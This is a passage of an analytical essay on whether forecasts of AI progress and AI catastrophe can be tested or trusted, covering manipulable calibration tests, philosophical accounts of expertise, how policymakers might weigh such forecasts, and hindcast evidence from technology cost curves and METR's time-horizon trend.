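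*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test that compares a forecaster's average probability with the share of events that happened. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by tracking the sum of the probabilities they have given minus the number of events that have happened. They say 50% if this difference is zero, 100% if it is negative, and 0% if it is positive. Whatever happens, the difference never moves more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 questions the average probability will be within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.

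This trick fails a full calibration test, which checks each stated probability separately. No fixed rule can guarantee a pass, because some sequence of events will defeat it. If an event happens whenever the rule gives it less than a 50% chance, and doesn't happen otherwise, the forecasts will be badly calibrated.

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can escape this by choosing each probability partly by chance, using odds that depend on the record so far. Events can't systematically contradict the forecasts if nobody can tell beforehand exactly what the next forecast will be. With the right odds, the forecaster is virtually certain to become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens and however little they know.

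Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that doesn't reject correct forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni later proved a version for tests that can reject a forecaster at any point, based only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. If such a test has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like.

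The proof treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses the outcomes and the forecaster tries to pass. A forecaster who knew which random process Nature was using could announce its true probabilities and would pass at least 95% of the time. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy Nature might choose. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that, under certain technical conditions, a single randomized strategy does almost as well against everything Nature could do. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about Nature's choice.

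Olszewski and Sandroni discuss three assumptions:

- The test seldom rejects someone who announces the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- It uses only the forecasts already made and the outcomes already observed.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several tests.

A rule that forecasters must have a Brier score below 0.18 breaks the first assumption. Someone who correctly gives heads a 50% chance on every fair coin toss will score 0.25 and fail. Nobody can expect to score better than that on fair coins, so the rule stops ignorant forecasters from guaranteeing a pass, but it also rejects people who know everything there is to know about an unpredictable subject.

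### Tests that are harder to fool

Comparing forecasters with one another is the most practical way around these results. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) multiplies the probabilities that each of two forecasters gave to what happened, and favours the forecaster with the larger product. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to a whole record. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, the test can identify that person as reliably as the tester wishes within a fixed time. The only exception, as *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains, is when the two forecasters' probabilities are close, in which case choosing the wrong person does little harm.

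Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead check calibration separately for each combination of forecasts, such as 40% from one person and 30% from another. If that combination keeps recurring, the event can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so at least one of the two will eventually fail. Someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. Whatever strategy an ignorant rival uses, it fails under all but a "small" set of random processes, though "small" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that those processes are unlikely to occur.

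Both tests work best when at least one forecaster knows the probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart point out that a group of ignorant forecasters can manipulate Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test together. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's own test usually prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, provided they don't coordinate their random choices, but it can also fail someone who knows the probabilities. Since nobody knows whether there are any experts on the future of AI, the winner of a comparison may only be the best of several unreliable forecasters.

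Instead of asking only for the next forecast, a tester can ask for a complete theory at the start. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to say in advance what probability they would give to each event after every possible history. For each theory, the test selects some sequences of events that the theory makes very unlikely, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. The sequences are selected so that, however the forecaster randomises, some histories would lead the test to reject almost any theory they might have picked. An ignorant forecaster can therefore no longer be sure of passing.

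This guarantee is limited. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test will probably reject an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they don't confidently recommend using it. Nobody could write down a complete theory of AI progress. A forecaster could publish some conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a new safety law if a serious accident happens, but partial theories aren't enough to prevent manipulation. In their earlier paper, Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can pass if the theory only ever covers a fixed number of periods ahead.

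Another approach restricts which theories are allowed. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider theories that allow someone to learn from data and then predict future frequencies. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed forecaster passes this test, and an ignorant one can't manipulate it. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) obtains a similar result for processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. That assumption would suit repeated draws from an urn much better than AI progress, where later systems build on earlier ones.

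Requiring all probabilities to lie between, say, 20% and 80% doesn't help, because Olszewski and Sandroni's earlier result still holds. The result no longer holds in general if forecasters must avoid a middle range, such as 40% to 60%, but this rule would also exclude anyone who correctly thinks an event has an even chance.

*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) shows that a tester who starts with probabilities over the processes that might generate the outcomes can usually separate informed from uninformed forecasters with a likelihood test. The test wrongly rejects informed forecasters when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without them. This seems a minor drawback, since the tester needs an expert least in those cases. For AI, however, two testers who disagree about how fast progress is likely to be could reach different verdicts on the same forecaster.

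### Applying this to a few dozen questions

Foster and Vohra's trick poses little threat in most AI tournaments. It requires the forecaster to see how earlier questions turned out before answering later ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave all their forecasts within a few months, long before most of the answers were known. The trick also needs many questions to work well. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove that the calibration error of such randomised strategies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, and that no faster rate is possible in general. Making the guaranteed error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many questions.

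However, an ignorant forecaster may pass a short calibration test even without a trick. Suppose someone gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, and that is the true chance of each. There is only a 27% chance that exactly seven will happen. A test that passes this person at least 90% of the time has to accept any number from five to nine, so it will also pass many people who say 70% when the true chance is 50% or 90%. The theorems also show that a longer record wouldn't fully solve the problem if testers looked only at calibration and the forecaster could adjust later forecasts after seeing each outcome.

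Comparing two forecasters is more promising, even with short records, as long as they disagree sharply. Suppose one gives independent events an 80% chance, the other gives them 40%, and 80% is correct. On average, it takes about 14 outcomes for the likelihood ratio to favour the better forecaster by 100 to 1. If they say 70% and 60%, and 70% is correct, it takes about 213. A few dozen independent questions could therefore settle a large disagreement about AI, but not a small one. If the correlation between AI questions is 0.1, however, 100 of them provide only about as much evidence as nine independent questions.

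## Can a forecaster be reliable if no one can show it?

Even if outcomes never reveal who is right about AI catastrophe, some forecasters may be. Suppose an economist called Rosa gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. People might make four different claims about her:

- Her forecasts on such matters are reliable.
- She has good grounds for thinking that they are.
- A layperson, such as a minister she advises, has good grounds for thinking so.
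- She or someone else could convince a doubter, starting from things the doubter already accepts.

Rosa could be reliable without knowing it. A minister who has kept Rosa's old forecasts may know her record better than she does. A doubter who distrusts the institute that scored her may still give no weight to the minister's reasons for thinking she is reliable.

If expertise is defined by true belief, Rosa only has to be reliable to be an expert. A government that wants to use her forecasts needs her to be knowably reliable, which means that she is reliable and someone can have good grounds for believing it. If the government wants to restrict what companies do because of her 10% forecast, it may also have to convince people who doubt her.

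### "Such is life"

In 2018 Goldman considered the objection that, if truth defines expertise, we often won't know whether someone was an expert until decades or centuries after their death. He agreed that this may be a common problem, "but such is life". The truth is well known to be difficult to find, and a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it.

This is a good answer for some forecasts of AI. If someone names the year in which machines will first do every job on a fixed list, others can find out whether the forecast was right by waiting.

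Waiting helps much less with probabilities. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050, historians will know the outcome but still won't know whether Rosa's 10% was a good forecast, because catastrophe usually doesn't happen whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. They would need to know how often situations like ours lead to catastrophe, and they will have seen only one. Goldman could say that there is still a fact about how often such situations would lead to catastrophe, but no one will ever be able to check it easily.

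If a forecast is vague, there may not be even a hidden fact about whether it is right. For example, until someone defines "artificial general intelligence", forecasts of its arrival may not be definite enough to be right or wrong.

Goldman's reply therefore protects the definition, at least for forecasts with a clear meaning, but it doesn't help anyone choose an adviser. Someone who accepts the reply can say there may be experts on AI catastrophe, but can't use the reply to argue for listening to Rosa.

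### Norman and the good informant

Goldman also proposed in 2018 that an expert is someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they couldn't solve on their own. It is hard to see how a forecaster could do this if nobody could ever tell that they were worth listening to.

The philosopher Edward Craig holds that a good informant must be recognizable as one. People who want to know something have to find someone who has the answer, and they can do that only by some visible sign. Goldman cites Craig's term for such signs, "indicator properties". An accurate informant is no use to inquirers who can't tell that person apart from the many inaccurate ones.

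Goldman would reply that an expert who has just arrived in town has the capacity to help even though nobody there has heard of them. In a similar case from Watson, your neighbour is a physician but you have no reason to know it, so you wouldn't treat their medical remarks at a barbecue as authoritative, even though they are. But a little inquiry would settle the matter in both cases, since you could ask where the neighbour works. No such inquiry would settle whether Rosa is reliable about catastrophe, so it seems that the newcomer can help people but Rosa's 10%, taken alone, can't.

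Rosa can still help in ways that don't require trust. If she points out a gap in a company's safety plan, engineers can check whether the gap is there.

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has a reliable power but no evidence of it. His case raises a different worry, about the forecaster's own position. Rosa would be much like Norman if her 10% came from a hunch and her hunches happened to be reliable.

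Reliabilists have tried to handle Norman's case by restricting which processes count. Some use the mental lists of good and bad processes that Goldman thinks people carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the truth of "Rosa's belief is justified" depends on the speaker's list. An engineer who has watched trend lines work for decades may count extrapolation as a good process, while a historian of failed predictions may not. If Rosa extrapolates, both could be speaking truly when they disagree about whether her forecast is justified. That may be how people use "justified", but the engineer and the historian presumably want to know whether the forecast is reliable, and their lists can't settle that.

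Jack Lyons adds the condition that a belief that doesn't come from reasoning must come from a mental system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's clairvoyance fails this condition if he got it last week from radioactive waste. A hunch about AI catastrophe would probably fail too, because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

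### Being right and being able to show it

A more radical reply is that Norman's critics ask for too much. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, the philosopher William Alston warns against confusing having a justified belief with being justified in thinking that the belief is justified. One of his examples is Keith Lehrer's claim that when a thing looks red to someone, they can't justifiably conclude that it is red unless they also know that the conditions are normal. Alston agrees that the conditions have to be normal, but asks why the person must also know that they are. The person would need that knowledge to defend a different belief, namely that their belief about the colour is justified.

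Alston finds a similar mistake in Bruce Aune, who argued that sensible people never accept a claim without considering who made it and under what conditions. Alston replies that this describes what would justify others in accepting the claim, not what justifies the person who made it. He also distinguishes being justified in a belief from the act of justifying it. Rosa might be justified in her 10% estimate but too busy or too inarticulate to defend it.

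We have good reason to accept some distinction of this kind. If every justified belief required a justified belief that its source was reliable, that second belief would require a third about its own source, and so on without end. James van Cleve argues that a theory leads to widespread scepticism if, under it, no source can justify a belief until we have reason to trust that source.

*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that people who escape the sceptic in this way rely on a kind of faith. The objection is fair against a forecaster who uses Alston's distinction as a defence. Rosa can say she may be justified even though she can't show it, but so can Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and someone who puts it at zero. They can't all be right, and the distinction doesn't help a listener choose among them.

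So Alston seems right about Rosa, since there may be nothing wrong with her belief even without evidence that she is reliable. But Aune seems right about the minister, who needs such evidence to decide whether to accept the belief on Rosa's word.

### Checking a source against itself

Rosa might try to supply the evidence herself, but her argument could be epistemically circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines such an argument as one that defends the reliability of a source using premises from that source.

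Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, shows how easily this happens with eyesight. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window because you see one. I can check by looking, but then I am relying on eyesight to test itself. A camera doesn't help much, because someone has to look at the photographs. If I check a large sample of such beliefs and find that 97% are true, I have relied on perception to check each one. My premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable, so the argument isn't circular in the crudest way, but I took that conclusion for granted when I collected the premises.

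Alston thinks this circularity is probably unavoidable for our most basic sources of belief, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Forecasting isn't one of these sources, and people can check a forecast of next year's benchmark scores without any forecasting, by reading the scores. A forecaster who tests a method against its own forecasts therefore can't defend the circularity as unavoidable.

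Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows what is wrong with such tests. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates, although she has no evidence that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is accurate on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If the gauge works, each step uses a reliable process, so reliabilists seem to have to accept her conclusion even though she has never looked in the tank.

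A forecaster can make the same mistake with a mathematical model. Suppose Rosa has a model that estimates the "general capability" of AI from the computing power companies use for training, and nobody has any other way to measure general capability. The model gives 40, 45 and 50 for the first three years. Each year Rosa writes down the model's figure, takes it as the true level, and notes that the model was right. After ten years she reports ten successes out of ten.

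Simulations can hide the same error. Suppose the model gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and Rosa uses the model to simulate which of them happen. About 80 will happen in the simulation whatever the real frequency is, so the forecasts will look well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.16. If only 40 of the events happen in reality, the Brier score will be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always answering 50%.

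Stewart Cohen pointed out that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before one has reason to think the source reliable. Rejecting reliabilism would therefore not be enough to avoid it.

Hilary Kornblith and others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that Roxanne's investigation goes wrong because it could never have counted against her gauge. They call this a no-lose investigation. Such investigations are common in arguments about AI. Someone worried about AI can treat every accident as proof of the danger and every quiet year as proof that the warnings worked. A sceptic can do the same by taking any failure as proof that AI is overrated and any success as proof that the task never required intelligence. To learn anything about their reliability, both would have to say beforehand what result would count against them.

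### What can a layperson go on?

Tyler Burge argues that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can accept both, so the layperson needs evidence about the experts themselves. In one of his examples, you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well believe them, but you would have reason to stop if you opened your eyes and saw that they were wearing a blindfold.

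A researcher who has worked with unreleased models knows things about current AI that an outsider doesn't, and a minister can find out who has had that access. This is a reason to prefer the insider's judgment about what AI can do now, and perhaps next year, but a much weaker reason to prefer it about 2050.

Goldman's five kinds of evidence are meant for people in this position. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use them but thinks novices can't use them well enough to settle a persistent dispute. An expert who makes confident judgements outside their field is an epistemic trespasser, and such judgements tend to be unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who rules on a dispute between experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge.

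Goldman suggests that laypeople can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Levy replies that well-prepared debaters can answer every objection whether or not they are experts.

Arguments about AI catastrophe are unusual in that much of what people say is easy to follow. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) looked at the reasons that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave for their extinction forecasts. One was that AI might cool the Earth to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. A layperson can understand this as well as a specialist can, but it is hard to see how either would use it to arrive at a probability of 3% rather than 0.3%. Debate can expose mistakes, such as a misreported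 benchmark score, but it seldom shows that anyone's probability is right.

**Agreement.** Suppose a layperson thinks that a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and that each expert is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. After one expert asserts it, the layperson should be 67% confident that it is true. If five experts reached that view independently and all assert it, the layperson should be 97% confident. If four of the five are only repeating what the other one says, the layperson's confidence should stay at 67%.

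Goldman shows that this can happen even when followers don't always agree with the leader. Someone who agrees 80% of the time adds no evidence if they are as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another, and that telling sensible reliance from herding takes knowledge of the field. Forecasters of AI read the same papers and can see one another's published estimates, so a layperson would struggle to say how many of their opinions are independent.

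Forecasters don't agree much about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Watson thinks that laypeople should suspend judgement when the experts within a field disagree about a new question, and that they can't turn to non-experts to settle the disagreement. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but a government still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

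Goldman treats **credentials** as another form of agreement. A degree confirms that the student has learned what the university's own experts accept, so it is only as good as their expertise. Nobody has yet established who the experts on AI catastrophe are, so no one is in a position to certify others. Levy notes that in lasting disputes both sides usually include people with excellent credentials, and this is true of AI. Superforecasters at least earned that title by forecasting well, though mostly on other subjects.

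**Interests.** Goldman points out that a bias affecting a whole field is harder for a layperson to notice than one person's financial stake. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias about AI. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Companies that sell AI also have obvious reasons to play down its dangers. A layperson who discounts everyone with a motive will have few people left to rely on, and won't know in which direction to correct the rest.

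Goldman argues that laypeople can sometimes check an expert's track record even if they have no opinions of their own about the subject, because a claim they can't assess at one time may be obvious to them later, as with the prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe. Once they have verified a few experts in this way, they also have some reason to trust people whom those experts have trained or vouched for.

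Levy doubts that this works where people need it most. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a government takes Rosa's advice and pays for precautions, and no catastrophe follows, it can't easily tell whether the precautions worked or there was no danger. Levy also argues that where track records are easy to read, people have usually already used them to settle the dispute.

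That last point seems too strong for a young subject. The public could not have known in 2021 that superforecasters would underestimate AI, but a few years of published results have made it fairly clear. Track records can give a layperson good grounds for trusting some forecasters on benchmarks a year ahead, but not yet on catastrophe, because no outcome there has become visible to everyone, as the eclipse will.

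Levy concludes that these kinds of evidence only extend people's existing trust to new sources. This is true even of the benchmark record, because its readers have to trust the organisations that ran the tests. That trust can be well placed, and it may be enough to give a minister good grounds, but it won't be enough for a doubter who also distrusts the testers.

### Should governments ignore forecasts of extinction?

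Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that a government that bases policy on forecasts of extinction should be able to explain the policy to the people it burdens. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt companies that had reasonable grounds to reject the forecast behind it. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or a guide for private decisions.

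Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. One is to point to similar past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers who choose different sets of past drivers might get estimates that differ by 20%, which is good enough for their purposes. For human extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution. They think neither comparison provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

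Another way is to calculate the risk from a well-supported theory. This works for asteroids, even though nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from records of thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

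That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a sceptic might accept if the forecaster had a good record. Long waits and one-off events make it difficult to establish such a record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exaggerating the probability of rare events also barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

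These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same independent questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration about rare events can therefore be detected when there are many such events to score, as with floods or plane crashes. The conclusion still holds for extinction, because nobody has 1,000 independent chances of an AI catastrophe to score.

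Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. They suggest that an unsure forecaster will therefore report the higher end of their range. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule by reporting the average, 0.505%. There is little reason to call that a distortion, since the average is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

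In reply, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. The two largely accept, however, that one can give probabilities to unique events, and only deny that anyone has a well-supported probability for this one. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* responds to a later article of theirs and rejects setting aside "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

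Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus at the time, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She notes that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts when they call a risk "negligible", and that different readers take such words to mean very different things. Probabilities also let people follow how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. It reached 70% on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators still denied that Russia would invade.

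That is one success on a question that people could check within months. Hickman's argument is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers, which are clearer than adjectives, but it gives less reason to believe those numbers.

A reader of the original essay made the simplest objection, that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

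Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it only determines who has to justify their position, and doesn't make a low estimate any more likely to be true.

### Weighing a forecast less

A minister who can't establish that Rosa is reliable can still give her 10% forecast some weight. Suppose the minister would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that Rosa is reliable on this subject. The minister would adopt her figure if she is reliable, but would stay at 0.1% if she isn't, because her forecast would then be uninformative. The minister's estimate should therefore be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%.

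The difference can affect policy. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000, in whatever units the government uses, and each of two measures would cut the risk by a tenth. Inspecting AI laboratories costs 5 and is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.5%. A ban on the largest models costs 50 and is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%.

| How the minister treats Rosa's forecast | Estimated risk | Inspections | Ban |
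|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 10% | yes | yes |
| Gives it a 20% chance of being reliable | 2.1% | yes | no |
| Ignores it | 0.1% | no | no |

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar case without relying on any one forecaster. It argues that even a 1% chance of the next decade bringing technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask what the 1% estimate is based on.

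They have a point, because this way of weighing forecasts is easy to abuse. One of their examples is a forecaster who announces, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. If the minister gave every such person a 20% chance of being reliable, anyone could change policy by giving a high enough probability. Low forecasts have much less effect. A 20% weight on someone who puts the risk at one in a million would lower the minister's estimate only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

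The weight given to a forecast should therefore depend on evidence about the forecaster, such as a good record on nearer questions about AI or arguments that have survived criticism. If there is no such evidence, as with the aliens, the minister should ignore the forecast. Rosa's forecast may deserve some weight, but much less than 20%. With a weight of 1%, the minister's estimate would be about 0.2%, and neither measure would be worth its cost.

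Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that less burdensome policies need less justification. A minister with modest grounds for trusting Rosa could reasonably pay for inspections without being able to convince every doubter. A ban would require much better grounds, and the people it harmed could fairly ask to see those grounds.

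## Can a tested method stand in for a track record?

Rosa's forecast deserves more weight if there is evidence that she is reliable, but she can't wait for a series of AI catastrophes to provide that evidence. She could instead show that her method has worked on other questions. Similarly, Sandra, the doctor in Bishop's example, could have relied on her model's success rate even if she had never assessed a heart attack patient before. But Sandra's model has a success rate with heart attack patients, whereas Rosa's method can only have one on questions other than AI catastrophe.

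### What the forecaster has to borrow

Goldman requires reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads from true starting beliefs to true conclusions. People can test this on any subject where they know both the inputs and the answers, so Rosa could borrow reasoning that has been tested elsewhere and apply it to AI. But the starting beliefs have to be justified too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their justification leads back through earlier beliefs to something like perception. A long-range forecast depends on many such steps, and testing one doesn't test the rest.

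Suppose a method predicts dates to within a year 90% of the time when its inputs are true, and Rosa's inputs have a 50% chance of being true. Her chance of being within a year is then only 45%, plus the chance that her inputs are false but happen to give the right answer.

To borrow a method's success rate, a forecaster needs all of the following:

- Someone fixed the method before testing it.
- The outcomes in the test had no influence on the method.
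- The forecaster applies the method correctly, without overriding it.
- The inputs are true, or close enough to the truth.
- The future resembles the test period in whatever ways made the method work.

The last condition brings back the generality problem, since people can disagree about which resemblances matter.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

Forecasts of technology costs come closest to meeting these conditions. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasts to test six proposed laws. In a hindcast, the researcher gives a method only the data up to a past date and compares its predictions with what happened next.

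One of the six was a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. Production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, the two laws give the same predictions. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so what one is forecasting matters more than which law one uses.

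A third law combined Wright's and Moore's. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors in predicting data it hadn't been fitted to, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. Anyone who had checked only the fit would have thought it a good law.

The test of Wright's law is an example of conditional reliability. The law predicts cost from the level of production, so the test shows how accurate the law is for someone who knows how much industry will produce. A real forecaster has to predict production as well, and the success rate doesn't measure how accurately they can do that.

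Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts should get worse. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that average from the latest cost. If we measure errors in units of one year's typical shock, the expected squared error *t* years ahead is:

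t + t²/m

The first term comes from the *t* further shocks that will have occurred. The second comes from misjudging the trend. An average of *m* changes has an expected squared error of 1/*m*, and extending it for *t* years multiplies the error by *t*, and so the squared error by *t*². The table gives the results for six yearly changes.

| Years ahead | From shocks | From misjudging the trend | Total | Typical error compared with one year ahead |
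|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.2 times |
| 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 4.4 times |
| 20 | 20 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 8.6 times |

At six years the two sources of error are equally large, and after that the misjudged trend matters more. A longer history reduces only the error from the misjudged trend. With 33 yearly changes instead of six, the total at six years falls from 12 to about 7. If the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same data, the expected totals are higher by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. With six changes, this raises the total from 12 to 20.

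Farmer and Lafond checked this with more than 6,000 hindcasts, covering 53 technologies and up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the observed errors. The hindcasts are therefore a good test of how fast errors grow, but a weaker test of their exact size.

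Some of the 53 trends changed direction or speed during the period, and the method passed its test with the resulting errors included in the hindcasts. But costs were harder to predict for technologies that improved faster, which is a bad sign for anyone forecasting AI.

Someone who had never forecast solar power could reasonably have used this method in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used it to estimate a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their confidence in that estimate came mainly from evidence about other technologies. They also mention that, for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

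Using the same method for AI is harder to justify. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and a tonne of polystyrene is much the same product from one decade to the next. AI ability has no such stable unit. If AI did behave like these technologies, the typical error of a forecast for 2035 based on six years of data would be more than four times that of a forecast for next year.

Agreement between two tested methods adds less evidence than it seems to. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when Moore's law overestimates or underestimates a cost, Wright's law usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount.

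### METR's time-horizon trend

The nearest equivalent of Moore's law for AI abilities is the growth in the time horizons that METR measures on software tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

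METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019. It chose an exponential curve because that fitted the results better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Those results therefore can't also count as tests of the method. Only results from after March 2025 can, and they cover less than two years.

METR (2026) also changed the tasks in January 2026, replacing its set of 170 with one of 228. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

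Even with the tasks settled, a forecaster had to decide how much past data to use. METR's January figures gave one doubling time for the whole period since 2019 and shorter ones for recent years. The table starts from METR's figure of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and extends each trend for a year.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
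| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2023 predicted the result very well. But nobody had made a rule that the trend should start in 2023, and the other two starting points were just as easy to defend in January. Anyone who now says that "the METR trend" predicted the result has to show that they chose the 2023 starting point beforehand.

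Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI timelines for years, published a forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised this in case progress had sped up. She put the chance of more than 40 hours at about 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. The adjustment was also her own judgement, so the method's success rate, whatever it is, doesn't apply to the adjusted forecast.

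The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the time horizons. METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, although people's times vary and some people fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would move a predicted date by only about five months.

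The measurements have two larger problems. METR's January set had 31 tasks that were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The new set includes longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

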